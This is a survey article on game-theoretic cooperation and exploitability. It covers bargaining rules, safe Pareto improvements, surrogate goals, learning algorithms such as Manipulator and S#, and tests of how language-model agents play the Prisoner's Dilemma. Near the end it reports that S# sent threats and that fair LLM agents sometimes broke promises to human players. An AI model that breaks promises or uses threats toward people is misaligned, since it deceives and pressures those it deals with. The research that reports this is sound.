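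In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested giving each player what the *other* thinks is fair. Alice would get 4 and Bob 5, wasting only 1. Another reader objected that Bob's payoff would not depend on what he claims, so even a slightly spiteful Bob could claim everything and leave Alice with nothing. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more in order to give Bob a reason to be moderate.

Deterrence also depends on who else Bob deals with. If one person in ten accepts any offer, Bob gains by asking for 6 unless Alice cuts her acceptance rate from 83 to about 81 per cent. If more than five in six accept any offer, she can't deter him even by always refusing. Yudkowsky adds that Alice has to allow for Bob's alternatives. If Bob can make the same offer to someone else after she refuses, he loses nothing by her refusal.

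The rule has two larger gaps. First, once Bob has offered 4, Alice does better by accepting than by refusing, so Bob must know beforehand that her agent will follow the rule, including the random draw. Second, the rule needs a fair division to start from, and Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to that problem. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, but the players still have to supply those sets.

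### When nobody knows what the deal is worth

So far both players have known what each outcome is worth to the other. Suppose instead that Bob owns something Alice might buy, and each knows only what it is worth to them. Each person's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. They should trade whenever Alice values it more than Bob does, which would give them an average joint gain of $16.67.

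In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no arrangement can achieve this if taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises it. Their theorem covers any case in which the two figures are independent and their ranges overlap. The difficulty is that Bob gains by overstating his figure and Alice by understating hers. An arrangement that makes every worthwhile trade can make honesty the best policy for both only if it leaves each of them, on average, with the whole gain from trading. That would hand out the same gain twice, so an outsider would have to put in another $16.67 on average.

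Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best that Alice and Bob can do without a subsidy. They trade only when the gain is at least $25, which gives them an average gain of $14.06, or 84 per cent of what is possible. They can achieve this with a simple procedure that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Each trader names a price, and if Alice's price is at least as high as Bob's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, she names two thirds of her value plus $8.33, and he names two thirds of his plus $25. If the thing is worth $60 to her and $40 to him, she offers $48.33, he asks $51.67, and they lose a $20 gain. They miss 44 per cent of worthwhile trades, but only those with gains below $25.

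Honest bidding turns out to be the cooperative move in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Alice averages | Bob averages |
|---|---|---|
| Both name their true figures | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Alice is honest and Bob replies as profitably as he can | $3.70 | $11.11 |
| Both bid strategically, as in the equilibrium above | $7.03 | $7.03 |

The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the thing were always worth more than $60 to Alice and less than $40 to Bob, a fixed price of $50 would always work. If they could commit before learning what it was worth to them, they could accept an arrangement that sometimes leaves one of them worse off. In a market with many buyers and sellers, each has little influence on the price, and the loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. The theorem also assumes that nobody can check a trader's claim about what the thing is worth to them.

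Software might remove that last assumption. If Alice's agent holds her true figure, it could show the figure to Bob's agent. Doing so unconditionally would be foolish, because Bob could then ask for a dollar less. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton let agents commit to reveal their private information if the other agent commits to do the same. They prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

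Not everybody gains from disclosure. If both agents reveal their figures and split the gain, a buyer who values the thing at $100 gains $25 on average, compared with $28.13 under the strategic bidding above. Any buyer with a figure above about $85 would likewise prefer to keep it hidden. So Bob's agent has to refuse to trade with agents that won't disclose, and its threat to do so has to be credible. Some private information also can't be checked, because no record of it exists. And once Alice and Bob know everything about each other, they still have to decide how to divide the gain, as in the concert game.

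### Committing first

If Alice can show Bob, before he has settled on his own agent, that hers will always pick Bach, his best reply is to pick Bach too and get a payoff of 1. Bob can do the same to her, so both have a reason to commit first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may have committed before either finds out that the demands are incompatible. An agent could promise to back down if the demands clash, but that gives the other a reason to demand a lot.

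Bargaining can still end in conflict when agents can read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two assistants choosing a meeting time for their owners, Alice and Bob. The first slot gives Alice 3 and Bob 1, the second gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, the third gives each of them 1, and failing to agree gives them nothing. Alice suspects that Bob's program will demand the second slot but give way to any program that always picks the first, so she submits a program that always picks the first. Bob reasons the same way about hers and submits one that always picks the second. Although each program can read the other perfectly, the owners don't meet. Both had sensible beliefs about each other, but they were wrong. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues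 that greater ability won't necessarily prevent such clashes, since even extremely capable agents may start from different assumptions.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that even when agents want to make conditional promises, they have to reveal their strategies or source code to do so, which may be impractical.

### Making failure cheaper

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off as before, whatever the representatives would have done under the old instructions. Players can accept such a change, called a safe Pareto improvement, without agreeing on what would have happened or on what is fair.

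*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which Alice and Bob can each dare or swerve. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0, but he never would, since swerving is always better for him. Before playing, they sign a contract that has each of them write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and states what they then do.

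| Slips | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Alice dares, Bob concedes and she pays him 3 of her 8. If both dare, they draw lots and crash with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same as before. It is a reasonable assumption that the players will therefore make the same choices. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, both average 3.83 instead of 2.67.

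The contract makes a crash less harmful but doesn't change who has to swerve. If Alice always gave way to Bob before, she still does.

Some versions of Chicken have no such spare payoff, and for these Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a bet with an outsider. For example, in the same game without the conceding move, a crash gives the players −18 in total and every other outcome gives them 6. The players agree that if both slips say "dare", they won't actually crash. Instead, they will pay the 24 this saves to whoever holds a certificate, and split the loss so that each ends up at −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the certificate beforehand and share the price. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for it. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. The outsider must not be able to influence the play,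 and the players must not learn the price before they choose.

To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Contracts that allow payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it is the original bargaining problem with lower stakes. Payments made it harder to agree on an improvement, because they allow the players to shift gains from one to the other.

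DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution. Each owner submits a program with a default plan and a set of fallback outcomes. If the default plans clash and the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, if players don't expect to be punished for offering fallbacks, each does at least as well by offering some outcome that gives each player the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome. In the concert game, those payoffs are 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. A lottery that picks Bach, Stravinsky or staying at home with equal probability would give them those payoffs on average. Bob then gets no more from the fallback than from giving in completely, so it seems to give him no reason to be tougher.

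The fallback removes each agent's reason not to insist. Suppose both know that it will apply if they clash. If both insist, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1, the same as each would get by giving way, and an agent still gets more by insisting whenever the other is flexible. So both always insist and average 2 and 1, less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they averaged when a clash meant getting nothing. If they had kept insisting only a third of the time, the fallback would have raised their averages to 2.89 and 1.44.

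DiGiovanni discusses this danger in the 2026 agenda. One condition that might prevent it is that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the scheme. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. Whether the stricter condition is necessary is an open question. According to the agenda, the 2024 algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The results also assume that agents can check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, which requires much more than reading a promise.

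A surrogate goal may need less checking. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes agents that respond to a substitute threat as they would to the real one. Suppose Bob might threaten to destroy Alice's records unless her agent pays him. She makes the agent care as much about a worthless decoy file as about the records, and shows Bob that she has done so. He can now threaten the decoy and extract just as much, and if the agent refuses to pay, he destroys the decoy rather than the records. Unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, this leaves Bob no worse off, so he has no reason to resist it. It works only if he believes that the agent really cares about the decoy.

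A surrogate goal doesn't make Alice any harder to threaten, since her agent pays as often as before. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An owner who fixes the agent's demands first, knowing that only a decoy will be lost if negotiation fails, may set them higher than otherwise.

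## Can a learning algorithm guarantee its security value and still learn to cooperate?

Someone who chooses tit-for-tat or CAPRI for Alice has already worked out which moves count as cooperating and which opponents she is likely to meet. A learning algorithm may be given the payoffs, but it has to learn by playing whether Bob reciprocates, cheats, or is also still learning how to deal with Alice.

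### Regret

The usual guarantee for a learning algorithm is no regret. Alice's regret is the most she could have earned by repeating a single move in every round, against the moves Bob actually made, minus what she did earn. Several known algorithms bring the average regret per round down to zero or below in a long match, whatever Bob does.

A no-regret algorithm also guarantees the security value. Alice's secure strategy, which may mix several moves, earns at least that much on average whatever Bob does. The best single move against Bob's actual moves does at least as well as any mixture, so if Alice keeps up with that move, she earns at least her security value in the long run.

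In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating when Bob cooperates and 1 more when he defects. Every cooperative move therefore adds at least 1 to Alice's regret, so she can have no regret in the long run only if she almost never cooperates. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, point out that such a player averages 1 a round against tit-for-tat, whereas cooperating would have earned her 3.

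The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that Bob would have made the same moves whatever Alice did. Policy regret, a term from a 2012 paper by Ofer Dekel, Ambuj Tewari and Raman Arora, drops that assumption. It compares Alice's result with what she would have earned by following another strategy from the start, with Bob reacting to it. Here are both measures for a match of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat:

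| Alice's play | Her total | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses a long-run version of policy regret called adaptive regret. If Alice has no adaptive regret, she is also guaranteed her security value, provided her secure strategy is among those she compares herself with.

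Powers and Shoham accept that ordinary regret is a sensible measure in a game with many players, where one player's move hardly affects what the others do later. It causes trouble when the same few players meet repeatedly.

### What it costs to find out

Policy regret is a better target, but no algorithm can always keep it low. Suppose Bob either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, and Alice doesn't know which. The two strategies behave identically until she defects. She could average 5 by defecting against the unconditional cooperator, or 3 by cooperating with grim trigger. If she never defects, she misses 2 points a round against the cooperator. If she defects once to find out which strategy Bob is playing, she loses 2 points in every later round against grim trigger. The best she can do is toss a coin at the start to decide whether to always cooperate or always defect, which loses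 her an average of 1 point a round against either strategy.

Powers and Shoham offer two ways around this. One is to guarantee good results only against opponents who can't punish Alice forever, for example because they respond only to her recent moves, or because they play every move with some probability after any history. The other is to compare Alice's result with the best she could still achieve after the worst possible start. Against grim trigger, that is only 1 per round, so she meets the standard even if her experiment ends all cooperation.

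An agent can lose many points by exploring even when the damage isn't permanent. Suppose that once Bob has defected, he responds to Alice's cooperation by cooperating again only one time in a thousand. Alice would have to cooperate about a thousand times, losing a point each time, before she could tell him from a constant defector.

### Three requirements for a learner

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), Powers and Shoham set requirements for the average payoff a learning algorithm should achieve in a long match. The algorithm may miss each requirement by a small amount, epsilon.

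- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a class chosen in advance, it earns nearly as much as the best response to that opponent.
- Compatibility: two copies earn nearly as much as they would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- Safety: against anyone at all, it earns nearly its security value.

The safety requirement protects the agent against opponents outside the target class, in case the designer is wrong about whom it will meet.

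How much cooperation the criteria require depends on which equilibria count under compatibility. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that always defect would pass if only equilibria of the single round count, but fail if equilibria of the repeated game count too. The 2004 paper proved its results only for stationary opponents, who choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round, and defecting is the best response to any opponent of that kind.

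### Manipulator

For opponents that react, Powers and Shoham designed Manipulator. It assumes that Bob's next move depends only on the last *k* rounds, and it adapts an earlier algorithm of theirs, MetaStrategy. If Alice uses it, she does the following:

1. She makes an offer. She picks an outcome that gives both players more than their security values and plays her part. If Bob doesn't play his, she holds him to his security value until he does. She also makes enough random moves to see how he reacts to each of them.
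2. She records what he does after each possible sequence of *k* rounds. If the offer is earning her less than it should, she may switch to the best response to her records so far.
3. She settles on a plan. If Bob's behaviour fits a fixed rule with a memory of *k* rounds, she plays the repeating cycle of moves that earns the most against it. If it doesn't fit but he has accepted her offer, she keeps to the offer. Otherwise she responds to how often he has made each move.
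4. She checks her average. If it drops more than a small margin below her security value, she plays her secure strategy until it recovers.

Powers and Shoham proved that Manipulator meets all three requirements for opponents with a memory of *k* rounds. The learning period depends on the number of histories, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2ᵏ if Bob responds only to Alice's moves. That is 8 for a memory of three rounds and about a million for twenty. If he also responds to his own past moves, this number must be divided by the probability of his rarest move.

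The best responses show what kind of cooperator this makes her:

| Bob's strategy | Alice's best cycle | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternate defecting and cooperating | 4 | 1.5 |
| Always cooperates | Always defect | 5 | 0 |

Targeted optimality requires Alice to cooperate with people who make defection worse for her than cooperation and to exploit everybody else, so a designer who wants her to treat trusting partners well has to write that into her payoffs. The requirement also makes her easy to extort. An extortioner who occasionally makes a wrong move is in the target class, and her best response to him is to give in. With an extortion factor of 3, that would leave her with about 1.91.

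Safety is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to Alice's average over the whole match. Suppose Bob cooperates for the first 1,000 rounds, as tit-for-tat would, and she settles on always cooperating. He then defects in every round. If she checks only her overall average, as in the published outline of MetaStrategy, it takes 2,000 rounds to fall from 3 to 1. By then Bob has averaged 4.33, the most anyone can average against a player who averages 1. Alice has lost everything she gained from cooperating, yet she has still met the safety requirement. ARCTIC limits this kind of loss by capping the capital that an agent can build up. Alice could also check only her average over recent rounds, although with a short window she would mistake bad luck for betrayal more often.

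Powers and Shoham tested Manipulator over 200,000 rounds in many kinds of games. When playing a copy of itself, it earned more than any other algorithm they tried, and it had the best or nearly the best average in most games. It did worse in games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, because no deal can benefit both players. It also needs to know all the payoffs in advance and to see every move.

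### Leading, following and equilibrium

Manipulator's opening offer comes from Godfather, a strategy by Michael Littman and Peter Stone. Godfather never changes its offer, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it amounts to tit-for-tat. Littman and Stone's other leader strategy, Bully, commits to the move that gives it the highest payoff once the opponent has adjusted.

When the other player learns, a player can earn more by sticking to a move that would otherwise be worse for her. In one of Powers and Shoham's examples, Alice can move up or down, and moving down earns her one point more whatever Bob does. If she keeps moving down, a learning Bob will settle on left, his best reply, which gives her 2. If she keeps moving up, he will settle on right, which gives her 3. No-regret learning would lead her to move down.

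Godfather did better than Manipulator in the Prisoner's Dilemma tests. Godfather doesn't explore, so its offer is clearer, and it waits longer for the opponent to accept. The same persistence hurt its results in games where one of the players has to adapt.

AWESOME, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2003, converges to an equilibrium of the single-round game when it plays copies of itself, and learns the best response to any stationary opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns to defect in both cases. Powers and Shoham warn that in other games an opponent who adapts can potentially exploit it without limit, because it guarantees no minimum payoff. Burkov and Chaib-draa find that most learning algorithms for repeated games likewise settle on strategies that ignore the history of play.

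CMLeS, a later algorithm by Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone, converges to an equilibrium when it plays copies of itself, plays near-best responses to opponents with limited memory, and guarantees its security value. Convergence alone doesn't ensure cooperation, because always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Twenty-five algorithms compared

Proofs are of little help in predicting how an algorithm will do in a short match or against opponents outside its target class. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in the 144 types of game in which two players have two moves each and neither is ever indifferent between two outcomes. Each algorithm played all the others in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the researchers ranked them on six measures. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is best.

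| Algorithm | Mean rank | Average payoff, 100 rounds | Average payoff, 50,000 rounds | Worst case, 100 rounds | Worst case, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Godfather | 15.3 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 23 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 19 | 11 | 16 | 6 |

Exp3 and the other no-regret algorithms did badly. Minimising regret is central to the best poker programs, but two players have nothing to gain by cooperating in poker. M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner by Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich, did well only in the longest matches. Bully earned a lot but had some very bad results, probably because two stubborn players both get their worst payoff in games like Chicken.

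S++ ranked first or second on every measure, but Crandall also designed it, so an independent comparison would be useful. Before play begins, S++ computes a set of "experts", which are complete strategies such as proposing a fair outcome and punishing departures from it, trying to get the larger share, or playing the secure strategy. It also has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently aims for. It considers only experts that could reach that level, follows one of them for several rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

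Suppose Alice uses S++ with an aspiration of 4 a round, but earns only 1 because Bob won't let her exploit him. If each update moves her aspiration a tenth of the way towards her earnings, it falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. After the fourth update, experts that offer mutual cooperation can meet it. The researchers saw this happen in Chicken, where two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other and then settled on fair play. Against Bully, S++ learned to give way, so it protects its user's security value but not her fair share.

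### Learning to cooperate with people

S++ cooperated quickly with a copy of itself but not with people. People and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds across four games. People didn't cooperate consistently with one another either.

Crandall and colleagues then added a set of fixed phrases to the algorithm and called the new version S#. Before each round, S# can propose a plan, make a threat or comment on what has happened, and its messages describe the expert it is following. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. If Bob proposes a plan, S# gives priority to experts that fit the plan, as long as they could meet its aspiration. If none could, it ignores the proposal. Bob can therefore influence which expert S# chooses by lying, but his lies can't lower its aspiration.

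In the final study, 66 people played three games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled when players could talk, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without talking as people did when they could talk, and much more reliably when the copies could talk too. Many participants couldn't tell whether their partner was a person, although S# sent more threats and expressions of hate and less praise than people did.

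The copies of S# did better than people because they seldom stopped cooperating once they had done so for a couple of rounds, and because they usually did what they said they would do. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizable portion broke promises. The researchers estimate that if the people had behaved like S# in both respects, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

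Honesty may not be essential for winning people's cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment with 1,152 people in which language-model agents instructed to be fair got as much cooperation from people as other people did, while selfish and unconditionally cooperative agents got less. The fair agents, like the people, occasionally broke promises they had made before the game.

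S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk with them. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* examines this problem in a block-sharing game with two fair arrangements, one efficient but risky and the other less efficient but less risky. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such middle option between trusting Bob and defecting.

### A willing partner whom no algorithm can learn

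Loftin and Oliehoek proved that Alice can't learn to cooperate with every partner who is willing to cooperate with some fixed move and never holds a grudge.

Alice and Bob play a game that repeats for ever. In each round, both choose one of *N* moves, and Alice gets 1 if the moves match and 0 otherwise. She knows the payoffs and wants the highest long-run average payoff. Bob must be "open-ended", which means that if Alice repeats a move for ever, her long-run average payoff depends only on that move, whatever happened before. This rules out grim trigger. However, Bob may choose his strategy knowing which algorithm Alice uses.

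Suppose there are ten moves and Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one of them. Bob picks as his target the move she is least likely to settle on, then plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he plays the target whenever she played it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice has probably settled on a different move, so Bob's play stays random and she averages 0.1. She would have averaged 1 if she had repeated the target.

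Now suppose she never stops trying different moves. Bob predicts how long she is likely to stay with her current move, plays at random for that long, and then matches her for as long as she keeps playing it. She nearly always switches before he starts matching. She averages about 0.1, but would eventually have averaged 1 if she had stuck to any one move.

An algorithm might also decide at random whether to settle, in which case Bob uses whichever plan hurts Alice more. By Loftin and Oliehoek's general bound, with ten moves Alice's long-run average is at least 0.32 below what the best fixed move would have earned. This minimum shortfall approaches one half as the number of moves grows.

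Despite the theorem, she can still guarantee her security value of 0.1 by playing at random. She gets about the same from these Bobs if she settles or keeps switching. But she can't guarantee that she will find the available cooperation.

She never knows how long an experiment must last. Some real learners cause this problem. Fictitious play, for example, chooses the best reply to how often the other player has made each move. If Alice has made the same move for 1,000 rounds, she may have to make a different one for about 1,000 more before a Bob who uses this rule changes his reply. After a million rounds, she may need another million. Earlier guarantees, such as that of the "strategic experts" algorithm by Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo, avoid the problem by assuming that a trial of fixed length is enough whatever has happened before.

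The proof relies on very strange Bobs, who know Alice's algorithm and use that knowledge to avoid cooperating with her, even when they share her payoff and so hurt themselves too. When her algorithm decides at random whether to settle, Bob's strategy may not be computable, so we don't know whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable partner of this kind. Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that theorists should assume something about why Bob adapts, for example that he would use a complicated strategy only if he expected it to earn more than a simple one.

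### Acting on a guess

An agent that can't fully learn how its partner behaves has to act on predictions that may be wrong. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) proposes a way to limit the risk. The agent decides how much of its security value to put at risk and estimates how likely its prediction is to be correct. It then maximises its payoff within that limit, assuming that the other player will choose the best response to its strategy if the prediction is wrong.

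In Battle of the Sexes, Alice can guarantee an average of 2/3. If she predicts that Bob will go to his favourite film, and she is willing to average up to 1/6 less than that guarantee, she can go to his film with probability 3/4. She then averages 0.75 if she is right and at least 0.5 if she is wrong. In repeated play, Damer uses a rule that adjusts how much she risks so that her average never falls below her guaranteed amount.

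Predicting Bob's next move doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any prediction. To get cooperation, Damer has Alice estimate Bob's intentions instead. An attitude is a number that says how much a player values a point for the other player compared with a point for themselves. At 0 a player is indifferent to the other's score, at 1 they value both scores equally, and at −1 they care only about the difference between the scores. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with an attitude above 2/3 will cooperate whatever the other does, and one with an attitude below 1/4 will always defect. Alice estimates Bob's attitude from his moves and adopts one slightly higher.

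Damer tested this in a series of varied, randomly generated games. The variety probably matters because a small change in attitude shows in some games but not in others. If Bob's attitude is 0 and Alice adopts 0.1, she still defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so he can't see that she has become friendlier. But in a game where she can give him a whole point by giving up 0.05, she does so. Bob can see this and, if he reciprocates, becomes a little friendlier in turn. This lets trust grow without a large initial risk. If he doesn't reciprocate, she does him only small favours. Damer acknowledges that Bob can take these without giving anything up, or look for moves that seem generous but aren't.

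### Tit-for-tat for neural networks

A video game has far too many possible histories for Manipulator to keep records of them all. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (2017), the baseline in the Pong test, was an early attempt to bring reciprocity to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. It is designed to make Bob lose more than he gains from each departure from cooperation, and it doesn't learn his strategy.

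Before she meets Bob, Alice trains a cooperative policy and a defecting one, as in the same researchers' reward rule. She starts with the cooperative policy. After each of Bob's moves, she estimates how much more he can expect to earn from it than from the cooperative move, and adds the difference to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, she calculates how long she must defect to make him lose more than he gained, defects for that long, and then cooperates again.

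In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice has to answer a defection with two rounds of defection to leave Bob worse off, as with the fixed-length punishments in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. If Bob defects in every round anyway, his payoffs repeat 5, 1, 1, an average of 2.33, and hers repeat 0, 1, 1, an average of 0.67. Generous tit-for-tat gives the same averages when it forgives one time in three. Bob has no reason to cheat, but Alice still has a security loss of 0.33 a round if he always defects.

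She can reduce the loss to 0.1 by punishing with nine rounds of defection instead of two. But her estimates come from a neural network, and if an error makes a cooperative move look selfish, both players lose nine rounds of cooperation. Such errors may explain why two copies lost points to each other in the Pong test. Newer methods such as Advantage Alignment train agents to influence how the other player learns, but a designer who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff still has to add something like Manipulator's check on the average.

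## Are current AI agents both cooperative and hard to exploit?

Companies deploy agents built on large language models rather than tit-for-tat or Manipulator. Nobody chose a strategy for these agents, so researchers have to test them to find out how they play. The results depend on which opponents a test includes and which kind of exploitation it can detect.

### How released models play the repeated game

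Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the Prisoner's Dilemma to each model without naming it, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and moves labelled L and R. They asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Together, the answers give a complete strategy with a memory of one round, so the researchers could calculate how it would do against opponents the model had not played.

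All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. They differed more after a defection:

| Model | Closest known strategy | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Its average against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver, which defects only after being exploited | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 3 |
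| GPT-5 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift | 0% | about 100% | about 0.5 | about 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | 26% | 56% | 0.57 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay lose-shift with some randomness | 0% | 42% | 0.70 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the two before them. In a long match against a constant defector, a model that cooperates with probability *a* after being exploited and *b* after mutual defection will cooperate in *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*) of the rounds, losing 1 point each time.

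In the endless game all five strategies are partners, so no opponent can average more than 3 against them. Four of the five still leave their user well below the security value. GPT-4o's doesn't, but two players who use it never cooperate again after one mistake. The other four models may lose less in practice, because a deployed model usually sees the whole match and could notice that Bob never cooperates. But more history doesn't always help. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still played partner strategies, but the strategies of Gemini and Llama were no longer even Nash equilibria.

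With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama remained Nash equilibria. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, narrowly failed because a constant defector would average 3.01 against it instead of 3. But Claude also played Forgiver when the chance of stopping was 50 per cent, where a constant defector would average 3.67. When the researchers told the models that a match would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. With the usual payoffs, it would beat each of the others 32 points to 27.

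The owner's instructions matter at least as much as the choice of model. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" turned Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini into constant or nearly constant defectors, which are secure but can't cooperate. Telling the models to exploit the other agent did the same to all five. Adding "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" turned Claude and GPT-4o into unconditional cooperators, which get 0 against a constant defector. An owner could easily write either quoted sentence without meaning to choose an extreme strategy.

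### Four ways to make selfish models cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points and had them play four games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were a trust game, a three-player public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense. In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public-goods game.

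The benchmark then adds one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, a model keeps the same partner, has an 80 per cent chance of playing another round, and sees the last three rounds. Under reputation, it gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent history.

Under mediation, each player can let a third party with a published plan choose their move. The mediator knows who has delegated before it acts. A good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Alice delegates, she gets 2 if Bob delegates too and at least 1 if he doesn't. The result is both cooperative and secure in a single encounter, which CliqueBot achieved by comparing source code. Alice has to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

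A contract changes the payoffs by making one player pay another after certain moves. Suppose anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay them 1.5. If only one player defects, both then get 1.5, which is less than the 2 each gets when both cooperate and more than the 1 each gets when both defect. Cooperating is now Alice's best move whatever Bob does, and the amount she can guarantee herself rises from 1 to 1.5. The contract requires somebody to enforce the payment and a payoff that players can transfer, such as money.

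Each agent proposes a mediator or contract, they all vote, and each then decides whether to use the winning one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The second column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common and the others become rarer.

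| | Average score, equal mix of models | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's history | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In all four games, universal defection gives each player its security value, which is scored as 0, so a score below 0 is a security loss. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored −0.13 because it sometimes cooperated with models that defected. Under contracts, no model's average fell below 0, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though its score varied a lot between matches. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes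 "overly nice" under contracts.

The scores after selection suggest that defecting brought no advantage once a mechanism was in place. But the population contained only six general-purpose models, so the scores don't show how well the mechanisms would work against an agent trained to abuse them. Tewolde and colleagues leave testing such agents to future work.

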